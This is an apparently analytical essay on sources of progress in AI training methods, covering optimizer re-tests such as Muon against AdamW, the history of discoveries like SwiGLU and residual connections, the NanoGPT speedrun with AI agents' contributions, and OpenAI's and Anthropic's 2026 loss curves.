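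Some optimizers were also chosen for reasons other than speed. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a Portuguese language model, tested Muon on about 25 billion tokens before adopting it. Gradient size varied much less from step to step than with AdamW alone (0.077 against 0.191 on the paper's measure), which suggested that a long run would be more stable.

### What independent tests of Muon found

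In *AdamW or Muon?*, the blogger lucaslingle trained models with 4.7 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, using the method of Kaddour and colleagues to give both optimizers roughly equal time. Muon won by what lucaslingle calls a respectable margin. This counts against the prediction that AdamW would overtake Muon at around 7 billion parameters, but doesn't rule it out.

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that Muon improved benchmark scores at 1.2 billion parameters, the size at which Wen and colleagues found no improvement. The researchers pretrained models with each optimizer on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, then fine-tuned them. When both were fine-tuned with AdamW, the model pretrained with Muon scored 30.8 percent on grade-school mathematics problems and 33.3 percent on a programming test, while the one pretrained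 with AdamW scored 27.8 and 27.0 percent. Wen and colleagues had mostly used common-sense and reading questions. Moonshot's gains were also largest in mathematics and programming, so the choice of benchmark may explain much of the difference between the two studies. But the reported error ranges cover only repeated fine-tuning, so part of Muon's lead could come from chance variation in pretraining.

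*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on both data efficiency and training time. On two small language models and two vision Transformers, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. When compared by training time, Muon still did better on vision, but AdamW did better on language because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. Muon was also harder to tune. With one random choice of settings, its expected shortfall was 13.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for AdamW.

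That time penalty is probably much smaller in large runs. Muon does its extra calculation once per update, however many tokens the batch contains, and large runs use batches of millions of tokens. Moonshot puts the optimizer's share of the time at 1 to 3 percent. *Dion* (2025), which introduces a competing optimizer, objects that at the scale of Llama 3 405B the available software would repeat much of Muon's work on many chips, raising the overhead well above the 0.5 percent that theory suggests. According to Anderson, Nvidia had reported by April 2026 that its software ran Muon almost as fast as AdamW.

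Muon has since become the baseline for other methods, which face the same problem. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes adjusting Muon's weight decay as the learning rate changes. It reports faster training, with generally larger benefits for bigger models, but uses the same weight-decay coefficient of 0.1 for Muon with and without the adjustment. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, re-tested the idea on very small models. The adjusted version saved compute by a factor of 1.52 when both versions shared settings, but by only 1.03 when each was tuned separately, so most of the gain had come from the baseline's settings. The small remaining advantage was real, since the adjusted version won with all four random seeds at the smallest model size. The advantage also grew with model size, as the original paper had suggested.

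### Why re-tests and developers disagree

One reason is scale, which includes both model size and the amount of data. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the gain from matrix-based optimizers fell with model size but rose with tokens per parameter. Their 1.2-billion-parameter models saw at most 160 tokens per parameter. Moonshot trained its 15-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 for each parameter the model uses at a time. Developers who train relatively small models on very large amounts of data may therefore gain more from such an optimizer than the tests at 1.2 billion parameters suggest. This does not necessarily favor Muon, however, because SOAP overtook it when there was a lot of data.

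*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* finds, in tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters, that Muon loses less efficiency than AdamW as batches grow. Large batches let a company spread each update over more chips and finish training sooner. For a company with thousands of chips, the time saved could be worth more than the tokens saved in the re-tests.

Tuning may also explain part of the gap, because Moonshot's twofold gain may partly reflect a weak AdamW baseline. For a model with 545 million parameters, Moonshot used a learning rate of about 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues generally found the best values at a similar size to be between 0.004 and 0.008. However, the networks had different shapes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and Moonshot used the same low rate for Muon. *Muon* (2025) reports almost the same saving as Moonshot, but this is weak confirmation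 because it also transferred AdamW's settings to Muon.

I think the gain for a large model today is most likely between the 1.1x measured in the strictest re-test and Moonshot's 1.9x. Nobody has published a fully tuned comparison at the scale where companies use Muon.

### A few weeks or months of compute growth

Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate used earlier. At that rate, scaling soon adds as much effective compute as a new optimizer does.

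| Comparison | Gain | Time for compute to grow as much |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted weight decay in Muon, after tuning (Xin) | 1.03× | One week |
| Muon over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters (Wen and colleagues) | 1.1× | Three weeks |
| Shampoo over NadamW in AlgoPerf (Kasimbeg and colleagues) | 1.4× | Two and a half months |
| Muon over AdamW as Moonshot measured it (Liu and colleagues) | 1.9× | Five months |

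A developer also gets each gain only once, while compute has kept growing every year. AdamW dates from 2017 and Muon from 2024. Over those seven years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute about 78,000 times. Even if Muon doubled compute efficiency, that would equal only about 6 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This is some of the clearest evidence for the accounting claim, at least for this kind of algorithm.

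The evidence on the discovery claim is more mixed. Researchers proposed over a hundred optimizers without a theory for predicting which would work, and it took thousands of training runs to compare even a few of them. But the methods that did best in AlgoPerf and in the tests by Wen and colleagues share the idea of treating a layer's weights as a matrix rather than as a list of separate numbers.

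Small gains can still be worth having. An optimizer that is 1.1 times as efficient saves about $9 million on a training run that costs $100 million. But confirming that such a gain is real takes a lot of compute. The AlgoPerf organizers used about 49,000 hours on machines with eight chips each to score 18 entries.

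## How improvements to training methods were discovered

The most direct evidence on the discovery claim is the history of how researchers found particular methods. They found some by trying several options and keeping the best, others by having computers try thousands of options, and a few by reasoning before they ran any experiments.

### A gain with no explanation

In a Transformer, a feedforward layer follows each attention layer and processes every position of the text separately. The 2017 version multiplies its input x by a matrix W, sets negative results to zero (a function called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first step with the product of two calculations. In the SwiGLU version, the layer computes

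(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊗ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied item by item. One list therefore acts as a gate that controls how much of the other passes through. The extra matrix V adds parameters, so Shazeer made the layer a third narrower to keep the model's size and computation the same. The losses after full training were:

| Function | Without a gate | With a gate |
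|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | Not tested | 1.648 |

The gate lowered the loss in every pair, while the choice of function made little difference. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of these designs, "as all else, to divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, a paper from May 2026 that tries to explain this success, still describes the reasons for it as poorly understood.

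The discovery was less random than the joke makes it sound. Gates date back to the LSTM of 1997, and Yann Dauphin and colleagues had put this kind of gate into a convolutional language model in 2016 to help the training signal pass through many layers. Shazeer took a component with a known purpose and tried the obvious variants. Experience had narrowed the search to a handful of candidates, and he chose among them by experiment.

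### Methods found by machine search

Automated search finds designs by trial and error. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small network, the controller, to write descriptions of image classifiers. Their system built and trained each classifier, then used its accuracy as a reward, so the controller learned to propose better ones. It trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips. The search took three to four weeks according to one survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), and two weeks according to another, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), so it used between about 11,000 and 22,000 chip-days.

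The best network designed by neural architecture search (NAS) misclassified 3.65 percent of small test images, 0.09 percentage points less than the most similar earlier network. A hand-designed network had already reached 3.46 percent. NAS also produced the language model that did worse than a tuned LSTM in the re-test by Melis and colleagues.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much sophisticated search methods contributed to finding good designs. They chose designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early. On images, this random search had an error of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.89 for ENAS, a leading search method. On language, random search had a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS. Another method, DARTS, did better than random search. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers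 on architecture search supplied enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

Random search does not always match learned search. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a learned search found an image network over one percentage point more accurate than the one random search found with the same resources. But random search came close only because people had chosen good options in advance. The programs in these comparisons assembled a small block from operations already known to work, then repeated it in a fixed larger structure.

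The search that produced the Lion optimizer had fewer restrictions. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a computer write short programs from 45 mathematical functions. They first tested over two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW. They then used an evolutionary search that started from AdamW and repeatedly copied one of the better programs with a random change. This took a total of about 3,000 days of computing time on Google's TPU v2 chips, with many chips running at once.

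Many programs that did well on the small test tasks did worse on tasks 500 times larger, so the researchers needed further tests to select one. They then simplified the selected program, which divided a running average of the gradient by its own absolute value, leaving only a plus or minus sign, and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that it never used. The simplified version is Lion. The researchers reported that it trained image models with as little as a fifth of the compute, but it performed worse than AdamW on a version of BERT in the re-test by Kaddour and colleagues.

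Swish also came from a search. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, had a computer combine simple functions and train a small image network with each result. The best function was x × sigmoid(βx), where sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It raised the accuracy of two larger image networks by 0.9 and 0.6 points. With β set to 1, it is identical to a function that other researchers had already proposed by hand. Neither Shazeer nor Narang and colleagues found any benefit over ReLU in the standard Transformer, and in the runs by Narang and colleagues both functions ended with a loss of 1.865. Swish is now common because it is used in SwiGLU, which works equally well if the hand-designed GELU replaces Swish.

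These searches count against a strong version of the discovery claim. Searches with a lot of compute and little guidance found few of the important methods, and the successful searches started close to something people had already worked out.

### What published innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. Some examples:

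| Innovation | Year | Compute in published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4×10^19 FLOP |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8×10^19 FLOP |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among chips | 2019 | Negligible |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6×10^20 FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.1×10^23 FLOP |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9×10^23 FLOP |

The amount of compute used to discover an improvement was a poor guide to its value. The experiments in Shazeer's paper on gates used about 14 times as much compute as those in "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer. The Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips.

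Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these divide the same calculation among many chips. Because the result is mathematically identical, their inventors did not have to train a model to see whether it would still learn. But they needed many chips at once for a short time, in one case the equivalent of nearly 500 Nvidia H100s.

For 27 of the 36 innovations, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. But about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

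The 27 figures add up to about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. This is weaker evidence against the discovery claim than it seems, because published experiments are only part of the work. Barnett's totals leave out failed ideas, earlier research that an innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. They are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but the innovations may have required less, since people with less compute might have run smaller experiments or stopped bad ones sooner.

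### How companies divide their compute

Company accounts suggest that AI developers spend most of their research and development compute budget on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

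| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. The OpenAI figure is less direct because Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's compute bill with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

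The remaining 77 to 90 percent paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. These are also shares of spending. Experiments probably leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they would account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Some experiments test ideas that researchers already have, wherever those ideas came from. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in a podcast interview why experiments are needed before a long training run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" (quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Even a company that had derived its method from a theory that looked perfect would test it before spending $100 million. High spending on experiments therefore shows that theory is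 not reliable enough to do without them, but it doesn't show that the improvements were discovered through experiments.

Researchers describe compute as a serious limit, though not the only one. In a 2024 interview, Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, guessed that the company's Gemini program would go perhaps five times faster with ten times more compute. People who work on very small models have a different problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two frequent contributors to a contest for such models. They spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder, a news site. Better judgment about which ideas to try would save time and compute, but these accounts come from only a few people.

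### How discoveries reach labs with less compute

If finding a method takes far more resources than using it, a company that already knows the method should be able to skip most of the experiments. This happens to some extent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. DeepSeek's model took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and a very rough guess for o1 is ten times that.

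A rival can reproduce a training improvement without having the full method, because knowing that it is possible narrows the search. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. The leading companies read the same papers and can copy their smaller rivals too, and a technique that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow the gap. A follower also needs time to train a new model, during which the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, so learning from others had not removed their need for experiments.

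Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute, produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This fits the claim that compute helps researchers discover better methods, but these companies can also pay for the most sought-after researchers, so it is hard to tell whether compute or talent mattered more. A university could have run the original Transformer experiments, though.

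### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed public account of how training methods improve comes from a contest that Keller Jordan, the inventor of Muon, started in May 2024. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb wins. Each record-setting entry includes its code and a description of what changed.

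By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified each record by how original the idea was and where it came from. The speedups multiply, so their shares are again logarithmic:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | 55 percent |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32 percent |
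| Invented in the contest | 1.6× | 14 percent |

METR rated most records as shallow or moderate, meaning they required little originality or a routine use of expertise. Together, these records gave about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. One contestant gained 30 percent by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library, and another lowered a single setting from 30 to 15.

Systems work contributed throughout. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists six engineering changes that together saved about nine seconds when the record was under three minutes. The largest saving, three seconds, came from a faster version of the attention software. Among the machine-learning changes, removing one of the model's first layers saved 1.5 seconds.

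This mostly supports the discovery claim, but a record that imports an idea shows only that someone else had already found it, not how they found it. METR counts Muon as the contest's one breakthrough. Jordan drew on theoretical work about an older optimizer, Shampoo, for the idea of equalizing a matrix's directions, but the three numbers in Muon's formula came from a computer search for values that worked fast.

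The first 20 records cut the time by an average of 13 percent each, bringing it down to about three minutes by January 2025. The next 57 cut it by an average of 1.3 percent. Contestants began by applying methods that larger projects already used, and when those ran out, they had to invent more of their own. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

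After that, the decline stopped. METR found that the average percentage gain per record had stayed about the same since January 2025, as had the effort behind it. Its two interviewees' answers imply about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. At that rate, cutting the record from three minutes to 1.43 would have taken roughly 1,200 hours, about seven months of full-time work for one person. METR finds the steadiness somewhat surprising, since one would expect improvements to get harder to find.

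### What AI agents added to the speedrun

In mid-2025, AI agents struggled to reproduce improvements that people had already made, even with detailed hints. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for one speedrun record and asked them to produce the next.

A few months later, AI systems could make small improvements. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used OpenAI's o3 model in an evolutionary search over about 900 programs and cut the record from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, mainly by storing some large matrices at lower precision. By April 2026, the official list credited AI agents with contributing to four records. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but considered them similar to recent human entries. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which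 no human contestant had spotted.

The AI company Prime Intellect then tried a version of the contest where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the fewest training steps wins. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents over two weeks in May, using 14,000 chip-hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining published methods, but when the researchers required every idea to be new, the agents did not improve on the baseline. They also made the familiar mistake of testing a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have discarded good ideas.

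In a July test, METR gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, then calculated how much people would have had to spend to achieve the same gain. To match the best agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, people would have needed around $3,000, which buys a speedup of just over 1 percent. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its setup was wasteful.

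The next models did much better. In August, when the best human entry had reached 2,600 steps, Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access from a baseline of 3,290. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human entry, while GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent. No model found a fundamentally new method, and some had probably learned in training about methods similar to those they used.

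Almost all the models proposed the same good ideas, but they differed in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced, while stronger ones measured the noise, repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt performance separately but improved it together.

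Moonshot's model Kimi K3 also tested the idea behind Muon, which is that training goes better when the strengths of different directions are equal. Muon's formula makes them only roughly equal. K3 built a small numerical simulation and calculated new coefficients that made them more nearly equal. Training went worse with the new coefficients, so K3 changed its hypothesis.

These results fit the discovery claim, since agents made progress with thousands of trials and almost no theory. They support the self-improvement claim much less. AI can now do trial and error, and the best agent's share of the human gains rose quickly within a few months. But the test is very small, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would help with large models.

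### Advances that began with an argument

Several of deep learning's most important methods started with somebody working out why existing networks failed.

By 2015, researchers knew that deeper image networks were usually better, but only up to a point. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that very deep networks did worse even on the images they had trained on, so memorization could not be the reason. They reasoned that a deeper network should never have to do worse, because its extra layers could simply pass their input along unchanged. Ordinary layers evidently found this hard to learn. He and colleagues therefore made it the default by adding each block's input x to its output F(x):

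y = x + F(x)

Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so a block that should leave its input unchanged only has to learn to output zero. This reasoning suggested the design, and experiments then confirmed it. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on ImageNet from 27.9 to 28.5 percent without residual connections, but lowered it from 27.9 to 25.0 percent with them.

Attention has a similar history. In 2014, translation networks compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, then wrote the translation from that list. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio suspected that the list was too short to hold a long sentence, so they let the network draw on every word of the original and learn how much weight to give each one. With the same training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and translation quality no longer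 dropped on long sentences.

The Transformer, which kept attention and dropped the word-by-word memory, was also a reasoned response to the LSTM's limits. The rest of its design came from trial and error. According to a note in the paper, Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's inventors, designed and tested "countless model variants". Barnett's figure for the Transformer excludes any variants that were left out of the paper.

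The clearest success for mathematical theory is μP (maximal update parametrization), which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed to predict good training settings for large models from experiments on small ones. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and trying dozens of values on the largest model is too expensive.

In simplified form, the argument concerns one unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random and the terms partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. During training, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η, in directions aligned with the inputs, so the n changes add up rather than cancel, and the unit's output changes by about n × η. In a network twice as wide, the same learning rate would change the output twice as much. To keep the change constant, the learning rate for these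 weights must be proportional to 1/n.

The full theory gives similar rules for the other parts of a network. In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues used these rules to avoid compute-heavy trial and error on a model with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and applied its settings to the larger one, which did better than OpenAI's published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used only 7 percent as much compute as training the larger model.

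In 2024, experiments by Katie Everett and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly corrected the theory. They trained tens of thousands of models with up to 27 billion parameters and found that other parametrizations also let developers transfer settings from small models, and that a standard one with a suitable learning rate for each layer beat μP. The best learning-rate rules often violated the earlier theory's assumption about how closely changes in the weights line up with the inputs. Theory had identified which quantities to adjust, but developers needed a great many training runs to find the right amounts.

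These cases show that the discovery claim is wrong for some of the most important advances. It is more accurate for small improvements, such as the choice of gate, data filter or schedule, which are more numerous.

### Trial and error in other sciences

Scientists in other fields have also found things before they could explain them. Fritz Haber used thermodynamics to work out the temperatures and pressures at which nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into useful amounts of ammonia. But chemists could not predict from theory which cheap material would work as a catalyst, so Alwin Mittasch's team at the chemical company BASF tested thousands of candidates. Their iron catalyst made industrial fertilizer possible, and chemists needed decades more to work out in detail what happens on its surface. SwiGLU, likewise, was found by testing and works, but researchers have not yet explained in detail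 why.

Nobody concludes from this that chemists didn't understand chemistry. BASF used Haber's theory to decide where to look, much as Shazeer used his experience with gates, and the contrast with the two million random optimizers shows how much such guidance helps. If AI research is ordinary because it relies on experiment, then it is ordinary in the way that chemistry and medicine are, which is a weaker claim than that it improves as hammers do.

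Machine learning theory predicts much less than thermodynamics does. But a small machine learning experiment takes minutes or hours, needs no laboratory staff and produces a number that a program can read, which makes such experiments unusually easy to automate.

A skeptic can reply that fields that depend on trial and error tend to become more expensive. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, even though chemists learned to make and screen compounds far faster. The speedrun has not shown such a decline since early 2025, but a change to a two-minute training run is much easier to test than a drug or a frontier model.

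## Records from AI companies, 2022 to 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from small experiments or from models that companies released with few details about their training. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published records of their own training, and an outside evaluator reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. These records bear mainly on the accounting claim. They also cover the period after March 2025, when the regression on 809 language models ends.

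### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on code excluded from their training data. The last column converts each loss to a more intuitive number, e^(−loss), which is the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | About 0.99 | 37 percent |
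| GPT-4 (2023) | About 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Latest models (2026) | Below 0.80 | Over 45 percent |

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent, though he does not know what those capabilities will be.

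Cotra and Denain fitted the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. METR, which published the analysis, now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At 0.156 a year, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months, compared with four and a half years at the earlier rate.

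Even the slow early decline came mostly from one step, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years newer than GPT-4, had nearly the same pretraining loss. The exception in those years was GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025 with a loss similar to the later GPT-5.5's. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

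Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.05, using five times as much compute multiplies the loss by 5^(−0.05), or about 0.92. If compute grows fivefold every year, the loss therefore falls by about 8 percent a year. The absolute drop gets smaller as the loss falls. In one year, the loss would drop by 0.077 if it started at 0.99, but by only 0.062 if it started at 0.80.

The slowdown is stronger under the Chinchilla law. When compute grows steadily, only the gap between the loss L and the irreducible loss E shrinks by a constant fraction each year, so L falls by less each year as it approaches E. For the yearly fall to become seven times as steep, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow more than seven times as fast as before.

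OpenAI's measured loss fell much more slowly than the formula predicts for fivefold growth until early 2026, and much faster afterwards. From GPT-3.5 to the latest models, it fell by roughly 0.2 in four years, or 0.05 a year, somewhat less than the formula predicts. The formula's exponent comes from older models trained on web text, so it may not fit OpenAI's code. Still, the long stall from 2023 to 2025 needs explaining as much as the drop that followed.

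### Where the drop came from

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that covers both. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, which gw describes as common knowledge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then made larger runs on chips it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the null hypothesis that other explanations must beat.

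The size of the drop fits this explanation. With the same exponent of 0.05, going from 0.91 to 0.80 takes about 13 times more effective compute. At the usual fivefold growth a year, a company would need about 19 months to add that much. OpenAI could have reached 0.80 with 13 times more compute, or with four times more compute and methods three times as efficient. GPT-4.5 is further evidence that compute mattered, because with it OpenAI had already matched GPT-5.5's loss using a bigger model and the methods of early 2025.

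Better data probably helped too, and may have helped more on this test than on others because the test text is code. A training mix with more code would lower the loss even if the model improved little at anything else. Raschka cites choosing the share of code as an example of the unglamorous work that may have produced some of the gains.

The timing makes it doubtful that AI systems caused the start of the drop by improving the algorithms. Outside estimates cited by gw put the largest training runs at three to four months, so most of the methods behind a model from March 2026 must have existed by the end of 2025. In mid-2025, AI agents struggled to reproduce known improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun. They could write code and run experiments for OpenAI's researchers, but they are unlikely to have supplied the main ideas. AI help is a more plausible explanation for the later models, such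 as GPT-6.2 Astra, because agents improved a lot during 2026.

The bend in the curve may also be partly an artefact of measurement, a worry raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this, but notes OpenAI's admission that the amount of held-out text is small. More specifically, OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut a text into fewer tokens. Suppose a model's losses total 900 over a text of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.90. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into 950 tokens, the average rises to about 0.95, although the model predicts the whole text equally well. Such a change could have hidden some progress around 2024, but it would not make the loss fall in 2026.

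A recovery from two bad years of pretraining is therefore the best-supported explanation. This is compatible with the accounting claim, since more compute and better data could explain most of the recovery. But OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each model, so the share of the recovery that came from new methods is unknown.

### Anthropic's steadier curve

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in reply to OpenAI. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

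This also favors a recovery. Anthropic had not stalled, so it had less to catch up on. If AI-assisted research were the main cause of OpenAI's drop, Anthropic, which uses AI heavily in its own research, should show a bend at least as sharp.

The comparison is rough because the companies used different test texts and tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits each word into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token and would make its models look further ahead than they are. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. One way is to divide a text's total loss by its number of characters, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

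### Better scores at the same loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but its models improved a great deal. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, yet o3, released eleven months later, had an ECI score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. That 22-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150).

Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2, from December 2025, an ECI score of 152, which is 25 points above GPT-4o, released 19 months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year with almost no change in pretraining loss. The rate is approximate because GPT-5.2's score alone is uncertain by several points and the scores come from different editions of the index. Techkoll reports that Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores a lot but hardly changed the loss.

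Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts with a pretrained model and problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to one problem and four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The optimizer makes the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong solutions less probable, in proportion to these differences. Nobody labels the individual steps. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or starting again after a dead end, and its solutions become much longer.

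DeepSeek published the clearest example in January 2025. It trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 in this way, without first giving it worked solutions to learn from that were written for the purpose. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, went from solving about 16 percent of problems from a competition for strong high-school students to over 70 percent. According to DeepSeek's later figures, the training took about 100,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of what it had used to train DeepSeek-V3.

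A 4 percent increase in training compute would have improved performance very little if spent on pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Compute for the largest models takes about 17 months to grow that much. The estimated gain is similar to the roughly sevenfold gain that Ho and colleagues found for the Transformer, and far larger than any the re-tests found for a new optimizer. This is some of the strongest recent evidence against the accounting claim, at least if one counts only training compute.

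### A new way of thinking, or another use of scale?

Reasoning models use more compute per answer than earlier models. R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands during training. Before reasoning models, developers could not get much benefit from letting a model write for that long, so one effect of reinforcement learning is to make extra compute useful. The Transformer also made larger compute budgets useful.

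Later gains depended more obviously on scale. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had used for o1, its first reasoning model, and reported that performance was still improving. Microsoft AI (2026) reports a similar relationship for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Over many thousands of training steps, the model's scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, a developer has to keep multiplying its spending to keep improving at the same rate. Microsoft did not distill the model from a stronger one, so the rise in scores is fairly good evidence of what reinforcement learning can do by itself.

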